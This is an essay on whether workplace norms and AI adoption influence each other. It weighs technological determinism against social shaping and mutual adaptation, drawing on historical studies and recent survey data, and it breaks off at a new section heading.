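# Do organisational norms and AI adoption shape each other? Mutual adaptation, technological determinism and the evidence

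## What norms and adoption are, and what "shaping each other" means

Organisational norms are the shared, mostly unwritten expectations that guide behaviour at work, such as whom to ask for help, how much checking counts as careful and what credit to take. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many organisations have adopted AI for writing, research, programming and other work. Researchers disagree about how adoption and norms affect each other. Technological determinists think influence runs mainly from the technology to the organisation. Others think that people in organisations decide what the technology becomes, or that the technology and the organisation change in response to each other.

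Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has a team that builds Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and edits software. An engineer on that team who had a question about a piece of code used to ask whoever had written it. According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), the engineer now asks Claude first, and then considers whether to automate that kind of question. Fiona Fung, the director of engineering who gives this account, calls both the old and new ways norms.

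Whether they are norms depends on what the engineers expect of one another. A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave or usually do behave, backed by approval or disapproval. *Cultural influences on the effects of social norm appeals* explains that the psychologist Robert Cialdini and co-workers distinguished two kinds. A descriptive norm is what people believe others in the group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they believe others approve of. The two can differ, as when everyone on a team knows that colleagues skip the documentation but still disapproves of skipping it.

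A practice is what people regularly do, and it can change without any change in what they think is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of toothbrushing, which nearly everyone does in the morning, but not because other people do. The same entry sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms, in which people follow a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and to think people ought to follow it.

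A change in behaviour is not enough to show that a norm has changed. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers from across the company and interviewed 53 of them. One employee said that 80 to 90 percent of their questions now went to Claude, which describes a practice. Another disliked how often colleagues replied "have you asked Claude?" That reply is a mild reproof and the study's best sign of an injunctive norm. It also shows the norm affecting someone who would rather it did not exist.

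The company was describing its own product, its survey was not anonymous, and about half of those interviewed reported no change in how their teams worked together. Still, other studies describe a similar pattern. Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI*, interviewed 13 software professionals at four companies and found that developers were consulting AI instead of colleagues, which reduced peer learning. One intern saw asking AI as a kindness because it freed up senior people's time. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a developer at a small Italian firm worried about "less communication in the team". The change looks rarer outside software. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, used US polling by Gallup to report that most people who used AI frequently saw no change in collaboration.

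A formal policy, unlike a norm, is a written rule that somebody has the authority to issue and withdraw. Fung's team, for instance, requires every member to use Claude Code but lets small sub-teams decide how to run their planning meetings. A manager can change a policy with a memo. Norms are harder to change on purpose, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Ryan Muldoon. When Fung writes of norms "we rewrote", managers had, strictly speaking, rewritten policy, and a norm followed only if the engineers came to expect the new behaviour of each other.

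Norms about AI can also emerge without a policy. *Shaping new norms for AI* describes such norms forming as people coordinate locally, sometimes in support of the formal rules and sometimes against them. They can also discourage AI use. In a survey by the consultancy Blanchard, presented in Chief Learning Officer's *The rise of AI shadow culture*, 47% of respondents had seen colleagues judge or belittle others for using AI, the reverse of the reproof at Anthropic. The figure deserves only light weight, because Blanchard's business is workplace culture.

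Culture is the broadest of these terms because it covers an organisation's norms and the values and assumptions behind them. That breadth makes claims about culture hard to test, while claims about a particular norm, such as whom to ask first, are easier.

### Access, use and routine

Adoption here means the process of moving from access to AI, through individual use, to building it into routines. In *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, a review of 197 articles, Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) use the word only for the decision to implement AI, and treat willingness and actual usage separately. Their warning that an organisation can buy AI its staff hardly use applies under either definition.

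The newest American figures show how much the stage matters. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker, in August 2026:

- 49% of employees said that their organisation had integrated AI tools;
- 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year;
- 32% used it at least a few times a week;
- 16% used it daily.

Embedding lags well behind adoption. In May, only 14% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. More people use AI than believe their employer has adopted it, and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) found that one employee in five was unsure whether their employer had.

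Adoption looks smaller when measured by time. The GenAI Adoption Tracker found that 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, but that it took up only 6.3% of all working hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow", meaning that people use the tools in many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. In Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found that 12% of workers used generative AI in 2024, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about a quarter, though data from 2024 is already old for this subject.

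The measured share of firms using AI depends heavily on the question asked. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the Bureau's business survey up to early October 2026, when about 41% of firms with 250 or more staff used AI, compared with 21 to 28% of firms with fewer than 100. A year earlier, the figure for the largest firms was about 12%. But in November 2025 the Bureau changed its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function, so the rise can't be read as growth alone. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and put the share of firms using AI at 69%.

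"AI" also covers several kinds of system, which involve different norms. Predictive systems score, sort or forecast, for example by flagging a suspicious payment or estimating next month's demand. An organisation usually installs them on its workers' behalf, and the relevant norms concern whose judgement counts. Chat assistants answer questions and draft text. A worker can start using one without telling anybody, which involves norms about asking for help and admitting to using it. Agents carry out a chain of steps by themselves, so somebody has to decide who checks the result and who is responsible for it.

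Most use so far resembles the middle kind. In a 2025 Gallup survey, more than six in ten people who used AI in their jobs named chatbots or virtual assistants, and 14% named coding assistants. Software teams are further along. In Anthropic's internal records, the longest run of steps Claude Code took without human input averaged 9.8 actions in February 2025 and 21.2 six months later. Evidence about a forecasting system may be of little use for understanding a tool that acts this independently.

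### Three claims in one phrase

The statement that norms and AI adoption "shape each other" bundles together three claims:

- **A.** Existing norms affect AI adoption: whether it happens, how fast, and for what work.
- **B.** AI adoption changes norms.
- **C.** The loop closes: a norm that AI use has changed goes on to alter later AI use, or the AI system itself.

In Fung's team, A would hold if engineers already used to trying out their own unfinished product adopted Claude more readily than engineers without that habit. B would hold if working with Claude changed their expectations about whom to ask. C would hold if the new expectation then affected how engineers used Claude or how the team built Claude Code. Engineers who feared the reproof might ask Claude questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague, or the team might rebuild Claude Code around the questions people now ask it.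 The second effect is unusually direct here because the team tests prototypes on internal users and acts on their feedback, whereas most organisations buy their AI from somebody else.

A and B can each be true without the other. For example, a cautious hospital may put off buying AI for years and remain just as cautious afterwards. C requires B, but A and B can both be true without C. For example, a tolerance for experiments might speed adoption, and adoption might then change whom people ask for help. Influence would run in both directions, but through two different norms, so there would be no loop.

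Hard determinists hold that a technology's properties fix its social effects, while soft determinists hold that these properties push the effects strongly in one direction. Social shaping is the view that interests, choices and culture determine what a technology becomes and does. Mutual adaptation is a process in which an organisation and the technology as used there each change in response to the other.

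| View | A: norms affect adoption | B: adoption changes norms | C: the loop closes | Do organisations grow more alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard determinism | No, apart from passing delays | Yes, in the same way everywhere | No | Yes |
| Soft determinism | Somewhat: pace and detail | Yes, mostly in one direction | Weakly, too little to change the direction | Largely |
| Social shaping | Yes, strongly | Only through what people choose to do with AI | Possible, but not required | Only where interests and pressures are alike |
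| Mutual adaptation | Yes | Yes, differently from place to place | Yes | Not necessarily; early differences can grow |

Evidence for B does little to settle the dispute, because B is compatible with every view. The Claude Code story is mostly evidence of this kind. The views differ on A, and more sharply on C and on whether organisations with the same AI end up alike.

Evidence on AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically speed up or perform, counts against the strongest form of technological determinism. If the technology's properties determined its use, exposure should explain nearly all the variation in who uses AI. Bick and colleagues find that it explains some of the variation, but far from all. Henseke finds that exposure strongly predicts use, and does so more strongly where employees have a say in workplace decisions. A soft determinist can fairly reply that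 non-users are just adopting AI later. Skills or software budgets, as well as norms, could also explain the remaining variation.

### A third factor behind both

A rival to all four views is that a norm and AI adoption have a common cause, a third factor that produces both and makes them appear to influence each other. Good management is the obvious candidate. A well-run firm may have an open, helpful staff and also buy useful software early, without either one leading to the other.

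The adoption figures give good reason to worry about this. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger and more productive firms. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reported that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already. Gallup found that employees who strongly agree that their manager backs AI use are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently and 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree that it has transformed work. Gallup calls manager support the strongest driver of adoption, but this comparison doesn't show that support causes adoption. A capable manager might bring about the support, the frequent use and the transformed work, or people who already like AI might notice their manager's encouragement more. A survey taken at one time would show the same correlation in each case.

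The answer matters to anyone who runs a team. If B alone holds, the habit of asking colleagues will fade whatever a manager decides, and the manager can only adjust, perhaps by setting aside hours for the mentoring that used to happen by accident. If A and C hold, early choices have lasting effects. When junior members keep taking hard questions to senior ones in the first year, the seniors stay in practice at answering, and the expectation that they will be asked limits what the team hands over to the next, more capable system. If the team lets the habit lapse, it may find a few years later that nobody expects to be asked. But if good management produces both the norms and the AI adoption, copying Anthropic's etiquette for asking questions will change little else at a firm.

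## The case that technology sets the direction

A determinist would say that managers in all these cases decide less than they suppose. They can speed up or delay AI adoption and choose between vendors, but what the technology does well will mostly determine what kind of workplace they end up with. Few academics defend this view by name. Leonardi and Barley note in *Materiality and change* (2008) that "determinist" has become something of a slur among them. Tudge and Schmitt write in *Acting Upon Us* (2026) that the disciplines studying technology and society have "conclusively rejected" determinism, but whether that rejection covers the view described here depends on which version of determinism they mean.

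Political scientist Bruce Bimber's *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990) separates three claims that go by that name. The normative claim is that people let efficiency and productivity settle questions they used to treat as ethical or political. A hospital would fit this claim if it stopped asking whether a machine ought to deliver a diagnosis and asked only whether the machine was faster. The nomological (law-like) claim is that the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one course of social development, whatever people want. The claim about unintended consequences is only that technologies have social effects nobody foresaw.

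Bimber thought that only the nomological claim counted as technological determinism. On the normative account, people still determine the outcome, because their attitudes can change. Unintended consequences don't qualify either, because they don't follow from a law. Anthropic employees may have started replying "have you asked Claude?" without anyone planning it, but another company with the same model might see a different effect. Bimber concluded that even Karl Marx wasn't a technological determinist by this standard, because his theory relies on human motives to drive technological change.

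The slogan for this view comes from Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner asked whether technology develops in a fixed order and whether each stage forces a particular social arrangement on the people who use it.

Heilbroner thought technologies develop in a roughly fixed order. His evidence was that inventors often come up with the same invention at the same time, big leaps are rare (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500), and technical progress had always seemed broadly predictable. He argued that this is because each stage needs the knowledge and skill of the one before. For example, James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great difficulty getting a piston to fit its cylinder, and industrial technology had to wait for a machine-tool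 industry that could do such work routinely.

The hand-mill needed craftsmen, who could work at home and at varying times. The steam-mill needed operatives who came to the factory and worked while the machinery ran. Supervision passed from a master who knew each man to a manager in charge of many. The argument applies to norms because punctuality matters far more where one engine drives every loom than it does in a cottage.

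Heilbroner then substantially qualified this claim. The Soviet Union had much the same machines as the capitalist countries, so the steam-mill leads to an industrial manager, but not necessarily a capitalist. Engineers had credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, but Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Designers also consider workers' education and cost, so "the machine will reflect, as much as mould, the social relationships of work". Heilbroner called his qualified position "soft determinism", borrowing the phrase from William James, and tied it to a historical period in which technology changes fast and the institutions that might direct it are still rudimentary. On that reading, technology sets the direction partly because institutions are weak, and stronger ones could reduce its influence.

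### Factories, offices and a forecast for the 1980s

In the 1950s the industrial sociologist Joan Woodward looked for such effects in English factories. She worked at South East Essex Technical College, in a research unit partly funded by the Marshall Plan, according to the *Introduction* (2010) to a volume of essays in her honour. She surveyed 100 manufacturers and sorted them into three groups by how they made things: singly or in small batches; in large batches or on an assembly line; or in a continuous flow, as a refinery does.

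Production method predicted a firm's structure. The median firm had three levels of management in small-batch production, four in mass production and six in continuous-process production. First-line supervisors in mass production had nearly 50 workers each, about twice as many as in small-batch work and three times as many as in process plants. According to MDWiki's *Joan Woodward*, the successful firms in each group also shared a similar structure, and firms that strayed far from it tended to do worse.

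The determinist argument depends mostly on the link with success. An owner could organise an assembly line like a workshop, but doing so tended to cost money. Woodward concluded that technologies made demands which "had to be met through an appropriate organization form".

A group at the University of Aston in Birmingham soon challenged this. Hickson, Pugh and Pheysey (1969), in *Operations Technology and Organization Structure*, found that an organisation's size mattered more than its technology. In large organisations, technology affected only matters close to the work itself, such as the proportion of staff in inspection or maintenance, and had no relation to the wider hierarchy. In small ones, it affected the whole structure. Hinings and colleagues repeated the Aston work at nine manufacturers and again found that specialisation, written rules and standard procedures correlated with size.

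The Aston group might have found little effect of technology because it measured technology poorly. The sociologist Howard Aldrich objected in 1972 that the group had defined technology so broadly that its measure could only tell manufacturers from service organisations. Leonardi and Barley go further and point out that neither Woodward nor the Aston group studied particular machines. They called one part of a production system "technology" and another part "structure", and looked for correlations between the two.

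These studies support only a modest guess that an AI assistant could completely change a ten-person team but barely affect who reports to whom in a large bank. They also measured structure, not norms. Structure may affect norms, since a supervisor with 50 workers can hardly be the person everybody asks for help, but none of these surveys tested that inference.

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler made a bolder claim about computers in *Management in the 1980's*, a 1958 Harvard Business Review article that brought the term "information technology" into circulation. They predicted that in large companies, computers and mathematical methods would take over much of the planning that middle managers did. Many of those managers would lose status and pay as their work became routine, while some analysts and researchers would move up towards the top. Senior executives would take back decisions they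 had delegated. Leavitt and Whisler pictured the new organisation chart as a football balanced on the point of a church bell.

For most of the next quarter-century, little evidence supported them. Then companies began cutting middle managers. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (1993), by Alain Pinsonneault and Kenneth Kraemer, cites a 1988 estimate that information technology had eliminated about two million middle-management jobs in the United States, almost a third of the total. By the time the pair published *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997), nearly all Fortune 1000 companies said they had downsized since the early 1980s, and many people blamed computers.

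This is only tentative support for determinism, because earlier research had found that computers increased the number of middle managers. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993) explained the difference by who controlled computing and the company's other decisions. Top managers who controlled both used computers to reduce the number of middle managers, while middle managers used them to add to their own numbers where control lay lower down. The forecast of fewer middle managers therefore came true in some firms but not in others. The forecast that decisions would move back to the top is less well supported, because how centralised a firm already was influenced how it used its computers. The predicted rise of the analysts is harder to assess, because Leavitt and Whisler gave no figure to check it against.

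### How competition could leave little choice

If managers can use the same computers to opposite ends, a determinist needs to explain why organisations should all end up moving the same way. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) and called it military-economic adaptationism. It relies on selection and needs no law of history:

1. Some technologies give the groups that use them a military or economic advantage.
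2. Groups differ in whether they take up such a technology, often for reasons unconnected with the advantage, such as religion, law or taste.
3. Groups that take it up grow, and conquer or outsell the rest. Groups that decline it shrink, disappear or change their minds.
4. Eventually nearly every surviving group uses the technology, and has the habits and institutions that using it well requires.

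Any single group can refuse a technology, but competition removes the groups that do, so the population as a whole has little choice. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, for example, restricted firearms for more than two centuries, and could do so while no foreign power threatened them. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's leaders built a modern army within a few decades.

Dafoe limits this claim to certain conditions, the most important of which is the scale of analysis. People's choices may explain most of what happens in one place over a few years, but competition can select among the results of those choices across many groups and a long time. Competition also has to be strong, and the technology's advantage large enough, for that selection to finish before something else intervenes.

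How quickly firms using AI displace firms refusing it depends heavily on the size of the users' advantage. Suppose that each group starts with half of a market, and that every year the users' sales grow by a factor of 1 + s relative to the refusers'. The users hold 90% of the market once they sell nine times as much as the refusers, which takes t = ln 9 / ln(1 + s) years. That is 12 years if s is 20%, 45 years if s is 5%, and 111 years if s is 2%, by which time neither the firms nor the technology would look much like today's.

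For the economy as a whole, the present advantage is probably nearer the low end. Even if people got twice as much done in the 6.3% of American working hours that involve generative AI, the result would be a one-time rise in total output of only about 6%. Some firms gain far more than the average, particularly in software, where agents already do long stretches of work. The advantage will also grow as the models improve, so a determinist can reasonably argue that this calculation covers only the start.

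Competitive pressure also varies between organisations. A software start-up that doesn't adopt AI can lose its customers within months, while a public hospital, a university, a tax office or a company with a secure patent can go without it for years and stay open.

The mechanism is worst at explaining how fast AI has spread. The share of large American firms using it more than tripled in a year. Even allowing for the Census Bureau's change of question, firms without AI can't have gone bankrupt nearly fast enough to account for that. Most of the change must come from managers copying each other, or acting on what they expect competitors to do. Dafoe's account has room for groups that change their minds, but imitation, unlike bankruptcy, depends on managers' beliefs about what works and what a well-run company ought to have. It can spread a technology that gives no advantage at all.

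Competition also affects a norm only if the norm affects results. If companies whose engineers check AI-written code carefully lose fewer customers, careful checking should spread. But whether a junior engineer asks Claude or a colleague first may make no difference to sales for years, and then competition wouldn't change the habit. Several quite different sets of norms might also produce equally good results, in which case even fierce competition wouldn't make companies converge on one of them.

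### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machines can involve the same kind of choice. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied the automation of machine tools, which cut metal parts. After the Second World War, engineers had two workable ways to automate them. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape so that it could repeat them. In numerical control, programmers worked out the movements mathematically, away from the shop floor, and put them on tape as instructions.

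Numerical control won, and Noble argued that managers favoured it because it moved control of the work from the machinists to the office. The US Air Force, which cared more about performance than cost, paid for much of the development and bought the machines for its contractors. If Noble is right, machinists lost control because managers and generals chose the version that took it away, not because the technology required it.

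A determinist can answer that numerical control also cut complicated aircraft parts which a machinist could hardly have made by hand, so power over workers wasn't its only attraction. The Air Force's money also protected buyers from ordinary competition, and under Dafoe's mechanism, choice should survive where competition is weak. Noble's history therefore limits determinism more than it refutes it, but it is strong evidence against treating a technology's success as proof that it was the best available. A company buying a coding agent today has a similar choice. It can set the agent up so that the engineer approves each step, or so that a manager sees only the finished work. Both setups use the same model, but they would encourage different expectations about who answers for mistakes.

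The determinist's broader reply is that different local choices can still lead to a common result in the long run. Two towns may argue for years over where to put the railway station, and both will still end up setting their clocks to railway time. On this view, Stephen Barley's study of two hospitals that organised themselves differently around the same type of CT scanner shows only how much room for choice there was early on. Barley himself, writing with Leonardi, thinks researchers have shown often enough that one technology can have different outcomes, and would now learn more by asking why different organisations get similar ones. They don't think the answer has to be determinism. Ergonomists, for example, believe that a tool's design directly affects behaviour, which is why they redesign tools.

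However, if determinists treat every difference between organisations as temporary, no evidence can count against their theory. In a 1963 talk on *The Manager Of Tomorrow*, Leavitt admitted that the hardest part was deciding what "Tomorrow" meant. A determinist about AI also needs to specify a time period, as well as an outcome. For example, they could predict that firms in the same market with the same AI will differ less in whom their junior staff ask for help after five years than after one.

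### The argument over whether AI is inevitable

In October 2025, Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, revived the old dispute with an essay. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that AI able to take over entire jobs will arrive whatever anybody decides. Some of its evidence would have been familiar to Heilbroner. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and the Aztecs and the Spanish had separately developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracy. But the essay goes much further than Heilbroner in concluding that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, "regardless of what choices we make now".

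They also make an argument close to Dafoe's. The United States could nearly give up nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built and kept them. Barnett and colleagues put AI that replaces workers in the same class as the weapons. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no people there. If the gap between helping workers and replacing them is that wide, s would be very large and companies that kept people at every step would fail quickly.

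In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replied that people have steered technology before. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, and renewable energy couldn't compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had spent money on it for years. The wheel example is a good answer to the claim that societies always adopt what works, but a weaker answer to Dafoe, because no neighbouring people had carts either. Renewable energy is the better example because it involves a huge commercial market in which deliberate spending changed which option was cheapest.

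Drago also calls the Mechanize thesis unfalsifiable, arguing that its defenders can dismiss any technology people have done without as not decisive. The Mechanize essay's treatment of human cloning partly supports this criticism. Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, then set it aside because its advantages would take many decades to appear.

Some determinists dispute other parts of the Mechanize essay. The blogger keller, a self-described technodeterminist, complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that Barnett and colleagues give no real argument that a heavily automated world would be good. *human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what reduces people's control over their lives.

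Some critics of determinism ask who benefits from calling technological change "inevitable". Barnett and colleagues end their essay by advertising for software engineers. Drago thinks this explains their argument, because people who might hesitate to automate everyone's job are easier to recruit if they think it will happen anyway. Tudge and Schmitt argue more generally that determinism suits those who have grown powerful through technology because "it casts their choices as inevitable". Dotson (2015) had earlier linked determinist belief to a style of innovation that serves a narrow elite. But people with nothing to sell also talk this way. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds the same picture of AI as an outside force in the speeches of Bernie Sanders, the left-wing US senator, who wants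 a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the wealthy in response.

A motive doesn't make a claim false, and Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, has a commercial interest too. Drago also argues that people who truly believed an outcome was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. This isn't convincing, because a company can expect full automation no matter who builds it and still want to be the one that gets paid.

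The criticism of claims that AI is inevitable is stronger when it concerns their effect rather than the motive behind them. The managers who hear these claims also decide whether to buy AI. If they decide largely by watching and anticipating each other, the prediction will help bring about adoption, and widespread adoption won't prove that the technology's advantages were responsible. A manager is following a norm if they buy an AI assistant because every respectable competitor seems to have one and the board would disapprove of having none.

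## The case that organisations and technology change each other

In Noble's history, managers and generals chose between two machines that both worked. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker asked how people come to agree that a machine works in the first place. They borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that researchers should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. For example, physicists have believed in X-rays, which exist, and in N-rays, which don't. Under this rule, a sociologist can't explain the belief in X-rays by saying it was correct. Likewise, a historian can't explain a machine's success by saying it was better than its rivals, because people first had to agree on what "better" meant.

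Their best-known example is the bicycle. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists several groups who saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s differently, including its producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and "anti-cyclists". The young riders wanted a fast machine that took nerve to ride, while many women thought it was dangerous. Pinch and Bijker called this room for disagreement "interpretive flexibility". It ends in "closure", when the groups settle on one interpretation and stop arguing about the design.

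Closure can come about because a technology solves a problem it wasn't meant to solve. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes, Dunlop thought the air-filled tyre was the best cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and racing cyclists didn't mind vibration. Then it turned out to be faster, and it caught on for its speed. After 1898, people took air tyres for granted.

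A determinist could fairly claim this example too, because the air tyre was faster, whatever anyone thought of it. But its speed mattered only because racing cyclists cared about speed and other people took notice of them.

Wanda Orlikowski, who studies technology in organisations, argued in *The Duality of Technology* (1992) that determinism and social shaping are equally one-sided. In Orlikowski's view, determinists leave out the people who develop a technology and alter it in use. Pinch and Bijker explain how a technology gets its meaning, but neglect what the finished object makes easy or hard. Noble and other Marxist writers attribute the choices to managers and designers and treat workers as almost powerless. *The Social Construction of Technology* also criticises Pinch and Bijker's framework, and turns to organisational sociology and political economy for the wider structures that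 influence design.

Closure is also a difficulty, because if a design stops changing once the groups agree on it, everyone who gets the technology later has to live with that design, much as a determinist would say. Steve Woolgar and Keith Grint complained that social shaping becomes determinist again at this point.

Orlikowski thought the two camps kept disagreeing partly because they studied different organisations. One organisation usually designs a technology and another uses it, so researchers who study the designers see people making choices, while those who study the users see a finished product and its effects.

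### Misfits between a technology and its users

Mutual-adaptation theorists try to trace changes in both technology and organisations. Leonard-Barton (1988), in *Implementation as mutual adaptation of technology and organization*, attributed change to misalignments between the two. A new technology may clash with its users' procedures, require skills they lack, or make them look worse by the criteria their managers use to judge them. People respond by altering the technology, the organisation or both, which may expose another misalignment. Some of these cycles involve only a changed setting or an extra training session, but in larger ones people may reconsider the design of the technology or the way a whole department works.

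Suppose a customer-service team gets an AI assistant that drafts replies, and managers score staff on replies per hour. Checking drafts takes time, so staff stop doing it. The company could change the assistant to highlight doubtful statements, or change the scoring to reward catching mistakes. If it changes the scoring, staff may start to expect each other to check drafts carefully, and then find that the assistant doesn't show where its statements came from. The company would then have a reason to change the assistant too.

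This account makes the testable prediction that neither the organisation nor the technology will change much where the two already fit. It doesn't predict which will change where they don't. A soft determinist could add that it will usually be whichever is easier to change, and most customers of a large software company can retrain staff more easily than they can get the product rewritten.

*Integrating New Tools into Information Work* makes the stronger prediction that when an organisation successfully adopts a flexible computer tool, its tasks and tools keep changing in response to each other, while unchanged routines are more likely to be a sign of failure. The evidence includes four case studies, but the reasoning may be circular, since people may call a new tool a success partly because work changed after it arrived.

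### Rules built into software

Orlikowski's account draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, whose theory of structuration holds that social rules guide action and exist only because people keep acting on them. Jones and Karsten (2003), in *Structuration Theory and Information Systems Research*, illustrate this with office dress codes. Staff who follow the code keep it going for new recruits, but a different one can develop if enough people challenge it.

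Giddens wrote almost nothing about technology. Orlikowski added it to the theory through four influences:

1. People design, build, maintain and modify technology.
2. Technology makes some ways of working easier and others harder.
3. An organisation's norms, knowledge and resources affect how its members build and use technology.
4. Using technology reinforces those norms or, less often, changes them.

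Local conditions can greatly affect a technology's design. Orlikowski cites a comparison of the United States and Norway, where different funding, labour relations and cultural traditions led to very different versions of numerical control, the technology that prevailed in Noble's history of machine tools.

Orlikowski applied the model to Beta Corporation, a consultancy with over 13,000 employees that built software for clients, after eight months of fieldwork on five projects and 120 formal interviews. In the early 1960s, Beta's consultants worked by trial and error. As the firm grew, managers wrote down a standard method, which consultants often ignored. Senior managers then had technical staff build tools to automate parts of the work, and the staff based them on the written method. Managers therefore wanted uniform work before they had the software, which gave them a way to enforce it.

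Designing the screens of a client's program had been slow, individual work. With the new tools, a consultant entered the items to display and the software laid them out. One senior manager feared that without the tools, consultants' designs might vary too much. Consultants could still design a screen by hand, but this took longer, deadlines were tight, and those who went against the firm's expectations were usually reprimanded. When clients wanted something different, consultants often saved time by telling them that the tools could only work one way, without mentioning the manual alternative.

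On one project, the consultants secretly bypassed the tools through the underlying computer system for about a month. When this came to light, they got into trouble for not being "team players". But they also convinced their project managers that the tools were too restrictive, and technical staff modified the tools.

This case comes close to claim C, the closed loop. Beta's norms influenced the tools, the tools changed how consultants worked, and the consultants' resistance changed the tools. It is less clear whether a norm changed, because members of a team can evade a rule for a month without coming to expect anything new of each other. The evidence also comes from a single project, at a firm that wrote its own tools. Much as a soft determinist might, Orlikowski thought such revolts might become rarer, because recruits who had learned only with the tools would have a "trained incapacity"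 to work in any other way.

### One program in three companies

Orlikowski later decided that this model still treated technology as if it were more finished than it is. *Technologies-in-Practice* (1999), the working paper behind an article published in 2000, studies how people used Lotus Notes, a program from 1989 for sharing messages, documents and discussions. It distinguishes the program from a "technology-in-practice", the regular way a group uses it. The program's developers, at a small company called Iris Associates, used it to work together without much hierarchy, while two of their customers used it very differently.

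At Alpha, a large consulting firm, the chief information officer bought thousands of copies of Notes, hoping that consultants in different offices would stop solving the same problems separately. Most consultants barely used it. Orlikowski shadowed half a dozen managers and partners after their training and found that they spent an average of two minutes a day in Notes, usually to check for email. Alpha expected nearly everyone to bill most or all of their hours to clients, and many consultants didn't think they could bill time spent on Notes. Consultants also had to win promotion or leave, and one said that "people hide information because it gives them an edge."

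Alpha's roughly 40 technical staff had no billing targets and weren't part of the consultants' competition for promotion. They used Notes heavily to exchange solutions to technical problems, and some built their own databases in it.

The 50 customer-support specialists at Zeta, a software company, recorded every customer call in a Notes database. The database grew from about 4,000 entries in December 1992 to 35,000 two years later, by which time specialists said they could resolve up to half of their cases just by searching it. Before Notes, they had helped colleagues only when asked, but afterwards they browsed each other's open cases and left suggestions. This is the best candidate for a changed norm in Orlikowski's study, but it is evidence only of a new practice, because she doesn't report that anyone disapproved of specialists who kept their ideas to themselves.

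The evidence from Alpha supports claim A, that existing norms affect adoption, more than it supports the claim that one technology has different effects in different places, because a program that people open for two minutes a day has little chance to affect anything. The contrast within Alpha is still useful, since the consultants and the technical staff had the same employer and the same software, but the technical staff also knew far more about computers. Billing targets can't be the whole explanation either, since partners had none and some of them hardly used Notes. Zeta's managers had trained their staff intensively and changed appraisals to reward good database entries, so its success may be due as much to good management as to the team's cooperative habits.

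The software at Zeta also changed. Leonardi and Barley describe a 1996 study in which Orlikowski followed the department's call-tracking system for two years. Its designers had built it around their own idea of how specialists should work, which only partly matched the specialists' habits. As their habits and aims changed, the specialists commissioned modifications. This is better evidence of a loop than the revolt at Beta, because people developed new ways of working through using the tool, which then led them to alter it.

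### A short period for change

Tyre and Orlikowski found in *Windows of Opportunity* (1994) that most such changes happen soon after a technology arrives. *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, a summary of the research for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that users explore a new technology and fix unexpected problems in an initial burst. Their effort falls off sharply after the first few months. The technology and the habits around it then "congeal", often with problems still unsolved. Later changes come in spurts, when something goes wrong or users discover something new.

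Pressure to raise output, a lack of technical support and users' preference for tools that stay the same are among the reasons for this. Tyre had earlier studied a factory where engineers struggled to fit a new grinding machine into an automated plant. The engineers added a temporary manual step. It was inefficient, but operators soon came to rely on it, and when the grinder was fully working, they stopped the engineers from removing the step.

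If Tyre and Orlikowski are right, researchers' conclusions will depend partly on when they visit. In the first month, they will see people experimenting and arguing, and may conclude that users decide what a technology becomes. After two years, they will see people following a fixed system, and may conclude that the technology determined how people work.

This finding and the prediction that successful tools and tasks keep changing together could both be true, although they seem to conflict. A company that introduces new tools all the time may change continuously even though its use of each tool settles within months. AI could also be an exception, because vendors often replace the underlying models. Staff might start experimenting again with each new model, or they might use it just as they used the last one. Research on the factory equipment and office software of the 1980s and 1990s can't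 show which will happen.

### Physical causes without determinism

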